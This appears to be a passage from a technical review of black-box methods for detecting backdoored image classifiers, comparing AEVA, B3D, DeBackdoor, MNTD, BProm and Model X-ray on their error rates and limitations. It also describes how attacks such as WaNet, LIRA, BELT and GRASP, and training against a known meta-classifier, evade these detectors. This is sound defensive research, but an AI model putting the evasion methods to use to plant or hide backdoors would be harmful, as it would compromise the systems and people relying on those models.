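In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the centre, so a clean class would rarely have an anomaly index above 3. Wang and colleagues mistakenly write that an index above 3 indicates a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are.

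On CIFAR-10, AEVA detected 91.7% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of models had backdoors, only 17% of flagged models would have one.

A backdoored model is about 20 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged (91.7% versus 4.6%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 20. Odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. An inspector with reason to suspect the supplier might start from a probability of 10%, which a flag would raise to 69%.

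If AEVA caught every backdoored model, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 17% to 18%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At the Tiny ImageNet rates, 96.7% detection and 0.8% false alarms, about 54% of flags would be correct. For CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate is also less certain than the detection rate, because it rests on 11 models out of 240. The true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 8%, so the share of correct flags could be as high as 26% or as low as 10%. The 1% figure is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of the models on the market have backdoors.

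### Checking a flagged model

Most flags may be false, so an inspector should test a flagged model further before rejecting it, at least if replacing it would be expensive.

If the detector has reconstructed a trigger, the inspector can test it by stamping it on clean images that the search did not use. A trigger that works only on the search images is an artefact of the search. A few images are enough for this test. If the trigger works on all of 10 fresh images, the inspector can rule out a true success rate below 74% with 95% confidence, and 30 successes out of 30 rule out anything below about 90%. Success is suspicious only if the trigger is also unusually small, because a large enough mask can usually make the model assign images to a clean class too.

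A stricter version is to reconstruct the trigger from images of one class and try it on images of the others. Xiang and colleagues use this kind of transfer to separate planted backdoors from natural ones, which arise by accident in training. A planted trigger should transfer to every source class the attacker included. They advise reconstructing the trigger from more than one image but not many, because a trigger built from many images can pick up real features of the target class, which also transfer.

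AEVA flags a label without producing a trigger, so the inspector has no trigger to test on other images. With access to scores, the inspector can run B3D for the flagged label. With only labels, one option is to take the perturbation with the highest peak, keep its few largest entries, strengthen them, and add them to other images. If these pixels are part of a trigger, many of the images should change to the flagged label. A failure would be weaker evidence, since a perturbation computed for one image may contain only part of the trigger.

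Comparing the suspect with a trusted model helps identify the cause. If a candidate trigger also works on an independently trained model for the same task, the weakness probably comes from the data or the task, not from this supplier. If it works only on the suspect, a backdoor becomes more likely, but a reconstructed trigger can also exploit quirks of the model used in the search. Running the whole detector on the trusted model also helps, because it shows whether the same class stands out there. The trusted model needn't be good enough to replace the suspect.

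The inspector should also repeat the detection with new random seeds and, where possible, different clean images. B3D draws random masks and AEVA draws random nudges, so either can flag a class by chance in one run. The inspector should choose the rule for combining runs beforehand, for example by requiring a flag for the same class in at least four of five. If any single flag were enough to reject the model, every repetition would raise the false-alarm rate.

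Agreement between runs of the same detector is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. Two independent flags would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 80%. But if a clean model has a class that is easy to reach, every run may flag it, and the second flag then adds almost nothing. A check that could fail for a different reason, such as the comparison with a trusted model, is more useful than another run.

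## Searching by trigger type, and how accuracy changes with the attack

AEVA becomes less accurate as the trigger grows, because a larger trigger spreads the perturbation over more pixels and lowers its peak. Guo and colleagues measured this on Tiny ImageNet, training 60 backdoored models for each trigger size and attack (BadNets or Watermark). In their main test, which used 4 × 4 triggers, AEVA had identified 96.7% and 100% of the models. With larger triggers the rate fell to as low as 71.7%, and at 14 × 14 pixels (about 5% of the image) and above, AEVA could no longer find the infected label.

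Visibility protects a system from large triggers only if somebody looks at its inputs, yet Guo and colleagues dismiss large triggers because they are visible. Any passer-by could have seen the yellow Post-it in *BadNets*, but nobody checks each frame that a car's camera takes of a road sign.

The trigger's shape matters much less than its size. For each of three trigger shapes, AEVA identified 90% to 93.3% of 30 trojaned Tiny ImageNet models. It also identified all ten CIFAR-10 models with scattered trigger pixels, though ten models are a small sample.

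### Several infected labels

An attacker can also infect several labels, which interferes with the outlier rule. Guo and colleagues trained 60 CIFAR-10 models with a separate 2 × 2 trigger for each infected label. AEVA identified at least 78.3% of the models when fewer than three of the ten labels were infected, but it was not effective when three or more were.

The sample CIFAR-10 scores from AEVA's code repository show how this happens. One infected class scored 0.3643, and its anomaly index was 10.5. Suppose that more classes, starting with class 1, had the same score:

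| Infected classes | Anomaly index of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 |

With five infected classes, the median lies halfway between the two groups, so neither group is unusual. This model's infected class stands out more than most, which is probably why the rule works with up to four infected classes here but failed with fewer in the real test.

On Tiny ImageNet, infecting more than 14 of the 200 labels lowered clean accuracy to 57.6% or less, about three points below normal. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes the attack less stealthy. The drop may not matter much in practice, since a buyer rarely has a clean model to compare with, and the argument is weak for a ten-class model, where three infected labels are enough.

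Planting several triggers for a single label also weakens AEVA, but it lowered clean accuracy by at least 3.7 points in Tiny ImageNet models with four or more such triggers.

### Why all-to-all attacks leave no odd class

In an all-to-all attack, a single trigger affects every class, usually by making the model classify each one as the next. Every class is then equally a target, so if the backdoor raises one class's score, it also raises all the others and the median. No rule that looks for one odd class can detect this, whatever quantity it compares.

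The scores may not even rise much. Suppose an inspector stamps the attacker's exact trigger on equal numbers of images from ten classes. Each label receives 10% of the images, the same as with no trigger, so a search for a change that sends all images to class 4 would reject the attacker's trigger. AEVA's sum over source classes has a similar weakness, since only one of the nine source classes has a backdoor leading to the label under test.

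Using images from one source class at a time solves both problems. If all the images show class 3, the trigger sends them all to class 4, and class 4 stands out again. Popovic and colleagues use this approach to detect all-to-all attacks with DeBackdoor. An inspector worried only about all-to-all attacks needs to search just one source class, because every class has a target. A one-to-one attack could use any pair of source and target classes, so looking for one can take many more searches. A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs, and one with 43 classes has 1,806.

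### Trigger templates

DeBackdoor also changes what the inspector searches for. B3D assumes a patch, and AEVA assumes that the trigger concentrates perturbations in a few pixels. DeBackdoor instead takes a list of known trigger types and searches for a working example of each. It needs score access. Popovic and colleagues call each type's description a template, and it specifies which numbers the search may vary:

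- **Patch.** The search varies the location, size, shape and pixel values of a solid patch.
- **Blended.** The search varies a pattern over the whole image and the strength of the mix at each pixel.
- **Warping.** The search varies a coarse grid of k × k points, each with a horizontal and a vertical shift. The algorithm scales the shifts, interpolates them smoothly to cover every pixel, and bends the image accordingly.
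- **Faint noise.** The search varies a blended pattern under a much tighter limit on its strength. This template approximates LIRA, an attack in which a second network generates invisible noise for each image.

They also test photographic filters, such as one that inverts the colours of a greyscale image.

A suitable template can make the search far smaller. B3D adjusts 4,096 numbers for a 32 × 32 colour image. For warping triggers, Popovic and colleagues let k range from 3 to 6, so the grid contains only 18 to 72 numbers. The template also works for sample-specific triggers. A warp changes every image differently, but one grid produces all the changes, so the inspector needs to find only that grid.

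For each template and target label, the procedure is:

1. Start with a random trigger of the chosen type.
2. Make a small random change to it, for example by moving a patch or altering one of its pixels.
3. Apply the old and new triggers to a small batch of clean images, and compute a smoothed success rate for each from the model's class scores.
4. Keep the new trigger if its rate is higher. If it is lower, keep it anyway with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
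5. After a fixed number of steps, compare the rate with 95%. If it is higher, flag the model.

### The smoothed attack success rate

The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for a search. With 32 images it can take only 33 values, and a slightly better trigger usually changes no labels, so the rate stays where it was. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a continuous version that they call cASR. For each image, let δ be the target label's score minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive if the model outputs the target and negative if it doesn't. Then

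cASR = average over images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

The number λ controls the smoothing. If λ is 0, every image counts as 0.5. As λ grows, the value for each image approaches 1 if the target class has the highest score and 0 if it doesn't, so the smoothed success rate approaches the ordinary one. With a well-chosen λ, the smoothed and ordinary rates had a correlation of 0.9998.

Take three images, class probabilities as scores, and λ = 10. Under the first trigger, the target leads by 0.30 on one image (0.60 against 0.30), trails by 0.05 on another (0.45 against 0.50), and trails by 0.70 on the third (0.10 against 0.80). The search then changes one pixel of the trigger:

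| Image | δ before | Value before | δ after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.953 | 0.30 | 0.953 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.378 | −0.01 | 0.475 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 0.001 | −0.60 | 0.002 |
| Average | | 0.444 | | 0.477 |

The ordinary success rate is 1 in 3 for both triggers, so it doesn't favor the second. The smoothed rate rises by 0.033, almost all of it from the second image, which is close to changing its label. The third image improved by more but contributes very little because it is still far from the target. By contrast, B3D's cross-entropy loss gives the most weight to images with a low target probability. The smoothed rate better suits an attacker who wants the trigger to work on most images and can accept a few failures.

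An inspector who copies the published settings needs to be careful about which scores to use. Popovic and colleagues define the rate in terms of probabilities and report the best results at λ = 0.6. But if the lead δ is a difference of probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so at λ = 0.6 the smoothed rate can't exceed 0.65 and no model could reach the 95% threshold. The setting makes more sense with raw class scores, which have no upper limit, since a lead of 4.9 would be enough to reach 95%. If a service returns only probabilities, the inspector can recover the lead in raw scores by subtracting their logarithms. For probabilities of 0.91 and 0.06, the lead is ln 0.91 − ln 0.06, or about 2.7. Alternatively, the inspector can keep the probabilities and use a much larger λ, as in the example.

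### Simulated annealing

A search that accepts only improvements, known as hill climbing, can get stuck. It might find a patch in the wrong corner that no single change improves, although a patch in another corner would work perfectly. Simulated annealing avoids some of these traps by sometimes accepting a worse trigger, often at first and rarely later. A quantity called the temperature controls how often. At step k out of s, DeBackdoor sets it to

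T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where ε determines how quickly it drops. In standard annealing, the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by Δ is e^(−Δ/T). If ε is 100 and s is 10,000, the temperature is 0.49 at step 100, 0.081 at step 1,000 and 0.0097 at step 5,000. The probability of accepting a drop of 0.05 would be 90%, then 54%, then 0.6%.

Popovic and colleagues' tests are a better argument for annealing than the proofs they cite. In the tests, 10,000 steps were enough, and 1,000 were enough for warping and noise triggers. The proofs show that annealing reaches the best possible solution given enough iterations, and Popovic and colleagues count this among the reasons their method beats white-box rivals. But the proofs concern what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, so they offer little assurance about a real search. The classical ones also require the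 temperature to fall extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log k, where k is the step number. DeBackdoor's temperature falls roughly in proportion to 1/k for much of the search and reaches zero at the last step.

A cruder search does have a guarantee for a finite number of queries. Hwang and Seok consider an inspector who draws triggers at random from a template, tests each on fresh images, and accepts any whose measured success rate reaches the threshold. Let ρ be the share of random triggers that work, and suppose every trigger's true success rate is at least η away from the threshold. To keep the probability of failure below β, it is enough to test

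L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/β) triggers, on r = (1/(2η²)) · ln(4L/β) images each

both rounded up. If one trigger in 1,000 works, η is 0.2 and β is 5%, that comes to 3,689 triggers on 158 images each, or about 583,000 queries. Annealing should need far fewer, because the smoothed rate guides it, but the bound doesn't apply to annealing. The formula also shows how much depends on the template. If working triggers are half as common, the inspector must test twice as many, and if the template contains none, no number of queries will help.

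### A fixed threshold in place of an outlier rule

DeBackdoor flags a model if any trigger it finds has a smoothed success rate above 95%. Popovic and colleagues justify this figure by noting that most attacks are designed to succeed at least that often. The rule applies to each class separately, so it doesn't matter how many classes the attacker has infected. It also works for a model with only two classes, where an outlier rule is useless because both scores are always equally far from their median.

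The search needs a limit on how much of the image a trigger may change. Without one, it could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class, which would work on any clean model. B3D keeps the trigger small by minimising the mask, while in DeBackdoor the inspector sets a limit in advance. DeBackdoor's verdict depends on that limit, because the search can miss the attacker's trigger if the limit is too low and can find triggers that work on clean models if it is too high.

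### Results in the Trojan Detection Challenge

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition at NeurIPS 2022. The collection has 2,000 clean and backdoored models: small networks for MNIST, wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for GTSRB. The attacks use patches or blended patterns. These backdoors are harder to detect than ordinary ones because the attacker fine-tunes a clean model while penalising any statistical difference from clean models.

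DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets, and for patches on all except MNIST, where it scored 0.9. Each score is based on 62 backdoored models and 125 clean ones. DeBackdoor was better at detecting backdoors, naming the target label and reconstructing the trigger than AEVA, B3D, three detectors with fewer restrictions and all 39 competition entries. The best competition entry used a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models.

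The perfect results for vision transformers are useful evidence, since AEVA relies on a link between backdoors and adversarial perturbations that seems weaker in that architecture, and DeBackdoor doesn't use that link.

The comparison with AEVA and B3D calls for more caution. Popovic and colleagues ran both baselines themselves, and they tuned DeBackdoor's settings (λ, batch size and number of steps) on a subset of the same competition models. They present all three methods as working under the same restrictions, but AEVA uses only labels while DeBackdoor uses scores, which carry more information and should help it do better.

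Their explanation for the gap is also partly doubtful. They attribute the gap in part to DeBackdoor's smoothed success rate, because its AUROC drops when a large λ makes the rate nearly discrete, which they liken to the optimisation in AEVA and B3D. This is plausible for AEVA, but B3D already minimises a continuous loss. They also describe both rivals as hill climbers, whereas B3D follows an estimated gradient over a distribution of triggers. B3D's weakness is more likely due to a problem they identify in Neural Cleanse, which assumes that the planted trigger is much smaller than any trigger that works for other classes. B3D makes the same assumption, and it is false for many competition models.

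### Natural backdoors and the digit 8

The score is lower on MNIST because the patches, at up to 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, can cover about 13% of the image and overwrite part of the digit. When Popovic and colleagues ran the search on clean MNIST models, it placed most of its patches in the centre, where the digit is, and their success rates approached 100%. No size limit works well here, because if the inspector allows patches big enough to match the attacker's, the search can turn one digit into another.

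DeBackdoor named the correct target for 94.4% of the MNIST models with patch triggers, and all its errors involved class 8. An 8 contains most of the strokes of several other digits. Closing the left side of a 3 or drawing a bar across the middle of a 0 turns it into an 8. A patch that adds the right strokes will therefore push many images towards class 8 in any accurate model, whether or not it was trojaned.

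Popovic and colleagues call this a natural backdoor, which is different from a semantic trigger because no attacker planted it. Natural backdoors seem to favour particular classes. In clean models, the search most often did best for class 8 on MNIST, class 11 on GTSRB and class 75 on CIFAR-100. In backdoored models, the target classes it predicted were spread evenly, because the attackers had chosen their targets at random and the search usually found them. On MNIST, a flag for class 8 is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a flag for class 1. An inspector should also look at where the trigger is, because a patch in a corner of the image can't work by redrawing the digit.

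The fixed threshold doesn't prevent this kind of false alarm, because it is based on how often a trigger works, and a natural backdoor can work as often as a planted one. An owner's watermark causes a similar problem. Some companies train a model to give a secret answer to a secret pattern so they can later prove that a copy is theirs. DeBackdoor may flag such a model because the watermark behaves like a backdoor.

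### Warping and learned noise

The largest reported difference between DeBackdoor, AEVA and B3D is on WaNet, the warping attack. Popovic and colleagues tested all-to-one and all-to-all versions of WaNet and LIRA on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. DeBackdoor's AUROC was 1.00 in all twelve cases. AEVA and B3D mostly failed on WaNet. Both did better on LIRA, but still worse than DeBackdoor.

DeBackdoor's perfect score on WaNet is less impressive because the search had an unusually close description of the attack. Popovic and colleagues created the backdoors with grids of 3 to 6 points a side and searched over the same range. They say that other sizes make the trigger visible or ineffective, but the test still shows only that DeBackdoor can find a warp when its search uses the attacker's warping formula. An attacker who bends images by another formula might be harder to catch.

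LIRA is a better test of an imperfect template, because the attacker's noise differs from image to image and DeBackdoor looks for one fixed pattern. This works because the training has a side effect. A model that learns to respond to many slightly different noise patterns also learns to respond to some fixed ones, which Popovic and colleagues call by-products of the attack. But these work less reliably than the real trigger. The average smoothed success rates, in per cent, were:

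| Models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, warping search | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Clean, noise search | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| LIRA, all-to-one | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| LIRA, all-to-all | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

The 95% threshold suits WaNet but not LIRA, where four of the six average scores fall below it. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC and still miss many backdoors at its standard setting. If the ranking is perfect, the average scores give a minimum for how many backdoored models the threshold misses. For all-to-all attacks on GTSRB, the backdoored models average 59.3% and the clean ones 10.2%. With a perfect ranking, every backdoored model scores above 10.2%, so at most 58% of them can score 95% or more if their average is 59.3%. The threshold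 therefore misses at least 42%. By the same reasoning, it misses at least 34% of the all-to-all CIFAR-10 models and 25% of the all-to-one CIFAR-10 models.

Popovic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower threshold when the template only approximates the attack. On these models, a threshold of 50% would probably catch most of the LIRA backdoors without false alarms. But an inspector with one model doesn't know which attack to expect, and choosing the right threshold for a new template requires knowing how high clean models score. That takes clean reference models, which DeBackdoor was meant to work without. For all-to-one attacks, the inspector could instead compare the suspect's classes with each other, as the outlier rule does.

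There is also reason to doubt the all-to-all results. DeBackdoor searches for these attacks with images from one source class at a time and takes the best result over all pairs of classes. This should raise the scores of clean models too, because it is easier to change the label of similar images than of varied ones, and the maximum is taken over many more searches. Yet on every dataset, the published average scores for clean models are identical to the first decimal place in the all-to-one and all-to-all tests. Popovic and colleagues may have scored the clean models only with the all-to-one procedure. If so, the AUROC for all-to-all attacks compares results from two different searches, and false alarms could be more common in practice.

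### Many triggers in one model

Popovic and colleagues also tested c-BaN, an attack that uses a generative network to make many different patches and places them at random locations. They trained models with 2 to 10 triggers, and DeBackdoor detected the attack throughout this range. The baselines tended to improve with more triggers. They suggest this is because more triggers leave a larger footprint and a detector has to find only one.

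This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that AEVA gets worse with more triggers, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Guo and colleagues used fixed squares in different places, which can divide a perturbation into several lower peaks. c-BaN trains a model on patches in random places, so the model may learn to respond to a patch almost anywhere, which would give a search many more ways to succeed. The number of triggers alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a backdoor is to find.

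### Backdoors for one source class

An attack that affects a single source class is a hard test for detectors that look for a universal trigger. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor with several white-box methods on such attacks, including Neural Cleanse and FreeEagle, which constructs artificial internal activations for each class and looks for anomalies in the model's response. For patch triggers, the detectors flagged these shares of backdoored models, with false-positive rates of at most 5%:

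| Dataset and attack | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 7% | 71% | 88% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 21% | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, all-to-one | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, one-to-one | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| MNIST, all-to-one | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| MNIST, one-to-one | 23% | 78% | 100% |

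Neural Cleanse fails on these models, as expected from the earlier argument, because it searches for a small trigger that works on images of every class, and these models have none. B3D minimises the same objective, so it should fail here too unless the inspector runs it on one source class at a time.

DeBackdoor did worst on one-to-one attacks on GTSRB, flagging 76% of backdoored models with blended triggers and 74% with filter triggers. FreeEagle flagged 76% and 84%, respectively. Most of the figures for the rival methods come from the FreeEagle paper, while Popovic and colleagues trained new models with the same code for their own tests. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but the drop within the Neural Cleanse column is too large for the difference in models to matter.

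### Semantic triggers

In one experiment, the trigger was a scene that occurs naturally in photographs, so the attacker didn't have to add it. The models classified photographs into 20 ImageNet classes, including "ram". The backdoored models labeled most rams correctly but assigned a ram in a green meadow to a class that the attacker chose. DeBackdoor flagged all the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. FreeEagle flagged 62% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones. The other five methods, which included Neural Cleanse and the input filter STRIP, each flagged at most 31% of the backdoored models.

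None of DeBackdoor's templates describes a meadow. The search probably found something simpler with the same effect, such as a green tint or a grassy texture blended into the picture. If so, the result should extend to other triggers that consist mainly of colour or texture, but is less likely to extend to a trigger such as two people shaking hands, which a tint can't imitate. The experiment covers only one semantic feature in one source class, so its true-positive rate of 100% is weak evidence of how well DeBackdoor detects semantic triggers in general.

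### Attackers who know the method

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which scans for known kinds of threat and may miss a new one until somebody updates the list. They show that a template can sometimes detect an attack it wasn't written for, as the patch template did with c-BaN. They argue that it is hard for an attacker to break the underlying assumption that a backdoored model has a trigger with a high success rate.

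An attacker who wants one car to misread one stop sign may be satisfied with a trigger that works 90% of the time. The original *BadNets* triggers worked on 90 to 94% of stop signs, below DeBackdoor's threshold. The search might still flag such a model, because it often finds a trigger that works better than the planted one. On the competition's CIFAR and GTSRB models, the patches it found were usually more effective than the attacker's, though their textures were almost unrelated.

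This makes by-product triggers important to the method, but attackers can reduce them. Hwang and Seok describe two attacks that do so. BELT trains the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, so the exact trigger still works but similar ones mostly don't. GRASP shrinks the range of changes to the trigger that still activate the backdoor, which makes the trigger harder to find with gradient-based searches. Either attack should also make annealing harder, because annealing improves a candidate trigger in small steps and relies on near misses to measure progress.

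DeBackdoor's published tests cover eight attacks, none of them designed to evade it. Abad and colleagues found in their review that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. They also found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches. DeBackdoor's tests are considerably better than most in that respect.

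## Testing a model without reconstructing its trigger

DeBackdoor can find only triggers that its templates describe or happen to resemble. An inspector can avoid this limit by looking for a signature, which is a measurable difference between the outputs of clean and backdoored models. AEVA uses adversarial peaks as its signature. Other detectors use different signatures, and most learn them from reference models.

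### MNTD and its learned queries

MNTD (meta neural Trojan detection), the method of *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, treats detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole model. It needs score access and a small clean dataset. In the original tests, the inspector had 2% of the training set and the attacker had 50%. The procedure is:

1. Train many clean reference models on the small dataset, each from different random starting weights.
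2. Train many backdoored reference models on the same data. For each one, draw a random trigger, target label and poisoning rate. The trigger is either a small patch, often partly transparent, or a faint pattern over the whole image.
3. Create ten queries, which start as random noise, and send them to every reference model. For a ten-class task, each model returns 100 scores.
4. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to tell from those 100 scores whether a model is backdoored. At the same time, adjust the pixels of the queries to reduce its errors.
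5. Send the finished queries to the suspect model and give its scores to the meta-classifier.

Clean and backdoored models give similar answers to most inputs, so random queries do little to distinguish them. Adjusting the queries' pixels moves them towards inputs on which the two groups differ. This requires gradients only through the inspector's own reference models, so the suspect model can remain a black box. On malware classifiers, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) measured an average AUROC for MNTD of 0.919 with adjusted queries and 0.800 without.

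*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes two closely related methods. One runs each model on a set of trigger-like images called universal litmus patterns. The other records which single-pixel changes most affect a model's labels. Both then train a meta-classifier on the results.

MNTD used 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models for each task. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.920 for patches and 0.955 for blended triggers. Across all tasks, which also covered speech, electricity use and film reviews, it was at least 0.89. MNTD also detected attacks that the reference models did not include. For all-to-all attacks, the AUROC was at least 0.986, probably because MNTD never compares a model's classes with each other.

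All the training for the MNIST task took about 14 hours, but checking a model afterwards took less than 3 milliseconds. The method therefore suits a marketplace that checks many models for the same task better than a buyer with one model. The backdoored reference models are worth including, because a version of the method trained only on clean ones did no better than chance on MNIST models with blended triggers.

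### When reference models differ from the suspect

MNTD has done much worse in other groups' tests. *Model X-ray* reports average AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 on four combinations of dataset and network, with 2,048 reference models for each. Popovic and colleagues, whose DeBackdoor beat MNTD on the competition models, attribute MNTD's weakness to differences between the synthetic reference models and the models attackers produce.

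Such differences matter because a backdoor is only one of many things that affect a model's scores. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) names two others, the batch size and the number of training epochs (passes through the data). In the paper's tests, MNTD wrongly flagged about half of the clean models and missed about half of the backdoored ones.

Suppose one learned query gets a "truck" probability of 0.30 from clean reference models and 0.50 from backdoored ones, so the meta-classifier sets its threshold at 0.40. A supplier who trains longer may produce more confident models, which return 0.45 if clean and 0.70 if backdoored. The meta-classifier would flag both. The AUROC for this supplier's models would still be perfect, because the backdoored ones score higher than the clean ones. If suppliers all train differently, the scores of clean and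 backdoored models overlap, and the AUROC falls too.

This may explain why *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that MNTD can have a good AUROC and still be unable to determine whether an individual model is trojaned. The paper also found that slight changes to MNTD's settings sharply reduced its AUROC.

MNTD can work even when the reference models differ from the suspect. Because they had less training data, the clean reference models in the original CIFAR-10 tests classified only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean suspects, but MNTD still worked. When the developers trained the reference models on similar pictures from Tiny ImageNet instead, the AUROC for patches fell from 0.920 to 0.834. On a task of telling cats from dogs, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.90 when none of the reference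 models had the suspect's architecture. But these tests mostly changed one thing at a time, and a stranger's model may differ in several ways at once.

An attacker can also create a mismatch on purpose. An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can penalise suspicious-looking answers while training the trojaned model, and the developers found that such models always escaped detection. To counter this, they give the meta-classifier new random weights that the attacker can't know, then adjust only the queries. This version had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.97 against an attacker who trained against a different random meta-classifier.

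### BProm and the reused classifier

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced BProm, which tests how well a suspect model can learn a new task. It uses visual prompting, a way to reuse a classifier without changing its weights. For example, to make an ImageNet classifier read handwritten digits, one shrinks each digit image, surrounds it with a border of coloured noise, and chooses a different ImageNet class to stand for each digit. One then adjusts the border, which is the same for every image, until the classifier gives the right class as often as possible.

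Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor makes this harder because the target class in a backdoored model borders on every other class, unlike the classes in an ordinary clean task. They tested this by adapting backdoored CIFAR-10 models to STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset. After adaptation, models with one target class classified 32.9% of images correctly, compared with 24.3% for models with two and 23.4% for models with three. These results fit the argument, but the comparison included only backdoored models.

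The full method does not simply set a minimum accuracy. It has five steps:

1. Train ten clean and ten backdoored reference models on a small clean sample for the suspect's task. One type of attack is enough for the backdoored ones.
2. Find the best border for each reference model on STL-10, using gradients.
3. Find the best border for the suspect from its class scores alone, using a search method that needs no gradients.
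4. Send bordered STL-10 images to the reference models, and train a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to tell clean from backdoored models by their scores.
5. Send the same STL-10 images, with the suspect's border, to the suspect and apply the random forest to its scores.

For each attack, Huang and colleagues tested 30 clean and 30 backdoored ResNet-18 models. The AUROC was 1.000 for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.983 on GTSRB. The only triggers in the reference models' training data were *BadNets* patches, while the suspect models' backdoors included warps and sample-specific triggers. BProm also achieved an AUROC of 1.000 for three attacks when the reference models were ResNets and the suspect models were MobileNets.

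Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with these. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC for two blended attacks was 0.607 at a poisoning rate of 5%, rising to over 0.9 at 10% and 1.000 at 20%. Yet in the main test, BProm had a perfect score against the same two attacks at a rate of 0.3%. Some averages also differ between the text and the tables. For ResNet-18 models, the Tiny ImageNet average is 0.899 in the text and 0.979 in the table, while the ImageNet average is 0.9996 in the text and 0.957 in the table. The table averages match the individual results, so they are probably correct.

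The choice of new task can also affect detection. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the AUROC for warping triggers on GTSRB fell from 0.933 to 0.500, which is chance. They acknowledge that BProm performs poorly on all-to-all attacks.

BProm reportedly beats MNTD on CIFAR-10, scoring 1.0 against MNTD's 0.92 for patch triggers and 0.955 for blended triggers. The MNTD scores match those its developers published for their own, much less accurate models, so the two methods don't appear to have been tested on the same models.

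### Model X-ray and its maps of labels

Model X-ray needs only labels. It maps which label a model gives to the inputs around a few clean images. Any three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ define a flat plane in the space of all possible images, and every point on it has the form

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

for some numbers a and b. The inspector lays a grid of 100 × 100 points over the plane, extending far beyond the three images, and asks the model for the label at each point. Twenty such maps use 60 clean images.

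A clean model's map is usually divided among several labels, while in a backdoored model the target label tends to surround the three images and in some models covers 80 to 90% of the area. *Model X-ray* suggests that the backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label from almost anywhere, which is also the idea behind Neural Cleanse.

The method measures this dominance in two ways. One is the share of the map that has the labels of the three clean images. The other is the Rényi entropy of order 10,

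H = −(1/9) · ln(Σ pₘ¹⁰)

where pₘ is the share of the map with label m. Both measures are low when an outside label takes over. Suppose the three images show a frog, a ship and a dog, and the attacker's target is "airplane":

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 40% | 5% |
| Airplane | 30% | 85% |
| Frog, ship and dog together | 30% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.01 | 0.18 |

The published thresholds for CIFAR-10 are an entropy of 0.873 and a share of 18.4%, so either measure would flag only the backdoored model.

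Model X-ray computes its scores without reference models, but its developers needed models of known status to set these thresholds. The thresholds differ a lot between datasets. Because the shares are raised to the tenth power, the entropy depends almost entirely on the largest one. With natural logarithms, the CIFAR-10 threshold corresponds to one label covering about 46% of a map, while the GTSRB threshold of 2.040 corresponds to about 16%. With thresholds set this way, the method correctly classified 87.5% of the CIFAR-10 models, 93.75% of the GTSRB models and 100% of the CIFAR-100 models in a publicly available set. Judging by these percentages, there may have been as few as 16 models per dataset.

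The main test used 20 clean models and 140 backdoored ones, 20 for each of seven attacks, on every dataset. The average AUROCs were:

| Dataset and network | Entropy | Share of clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.985 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet subset, vision transformer | 0.879 | 0.944 |

The averages are somewhat inflated because they include LIRA models that barely work. The LIRA models for GTSRB classified only 12.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.4% for clean models, so any buyer would have rejected them after an ordinary accuracy test. The entropy measure's perfect AUROC on these models therefore has little practical value.

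Other attacks don't produce the expected map. The entropy measure can miss blended triggers. WaNet makes the regions of the clean labels larger than in a clean model, so a rule that flags small regions would miss it. For all-to-all attacks, the AUROC was 0.42 with entropy and 0.75 with the share of clean labels.

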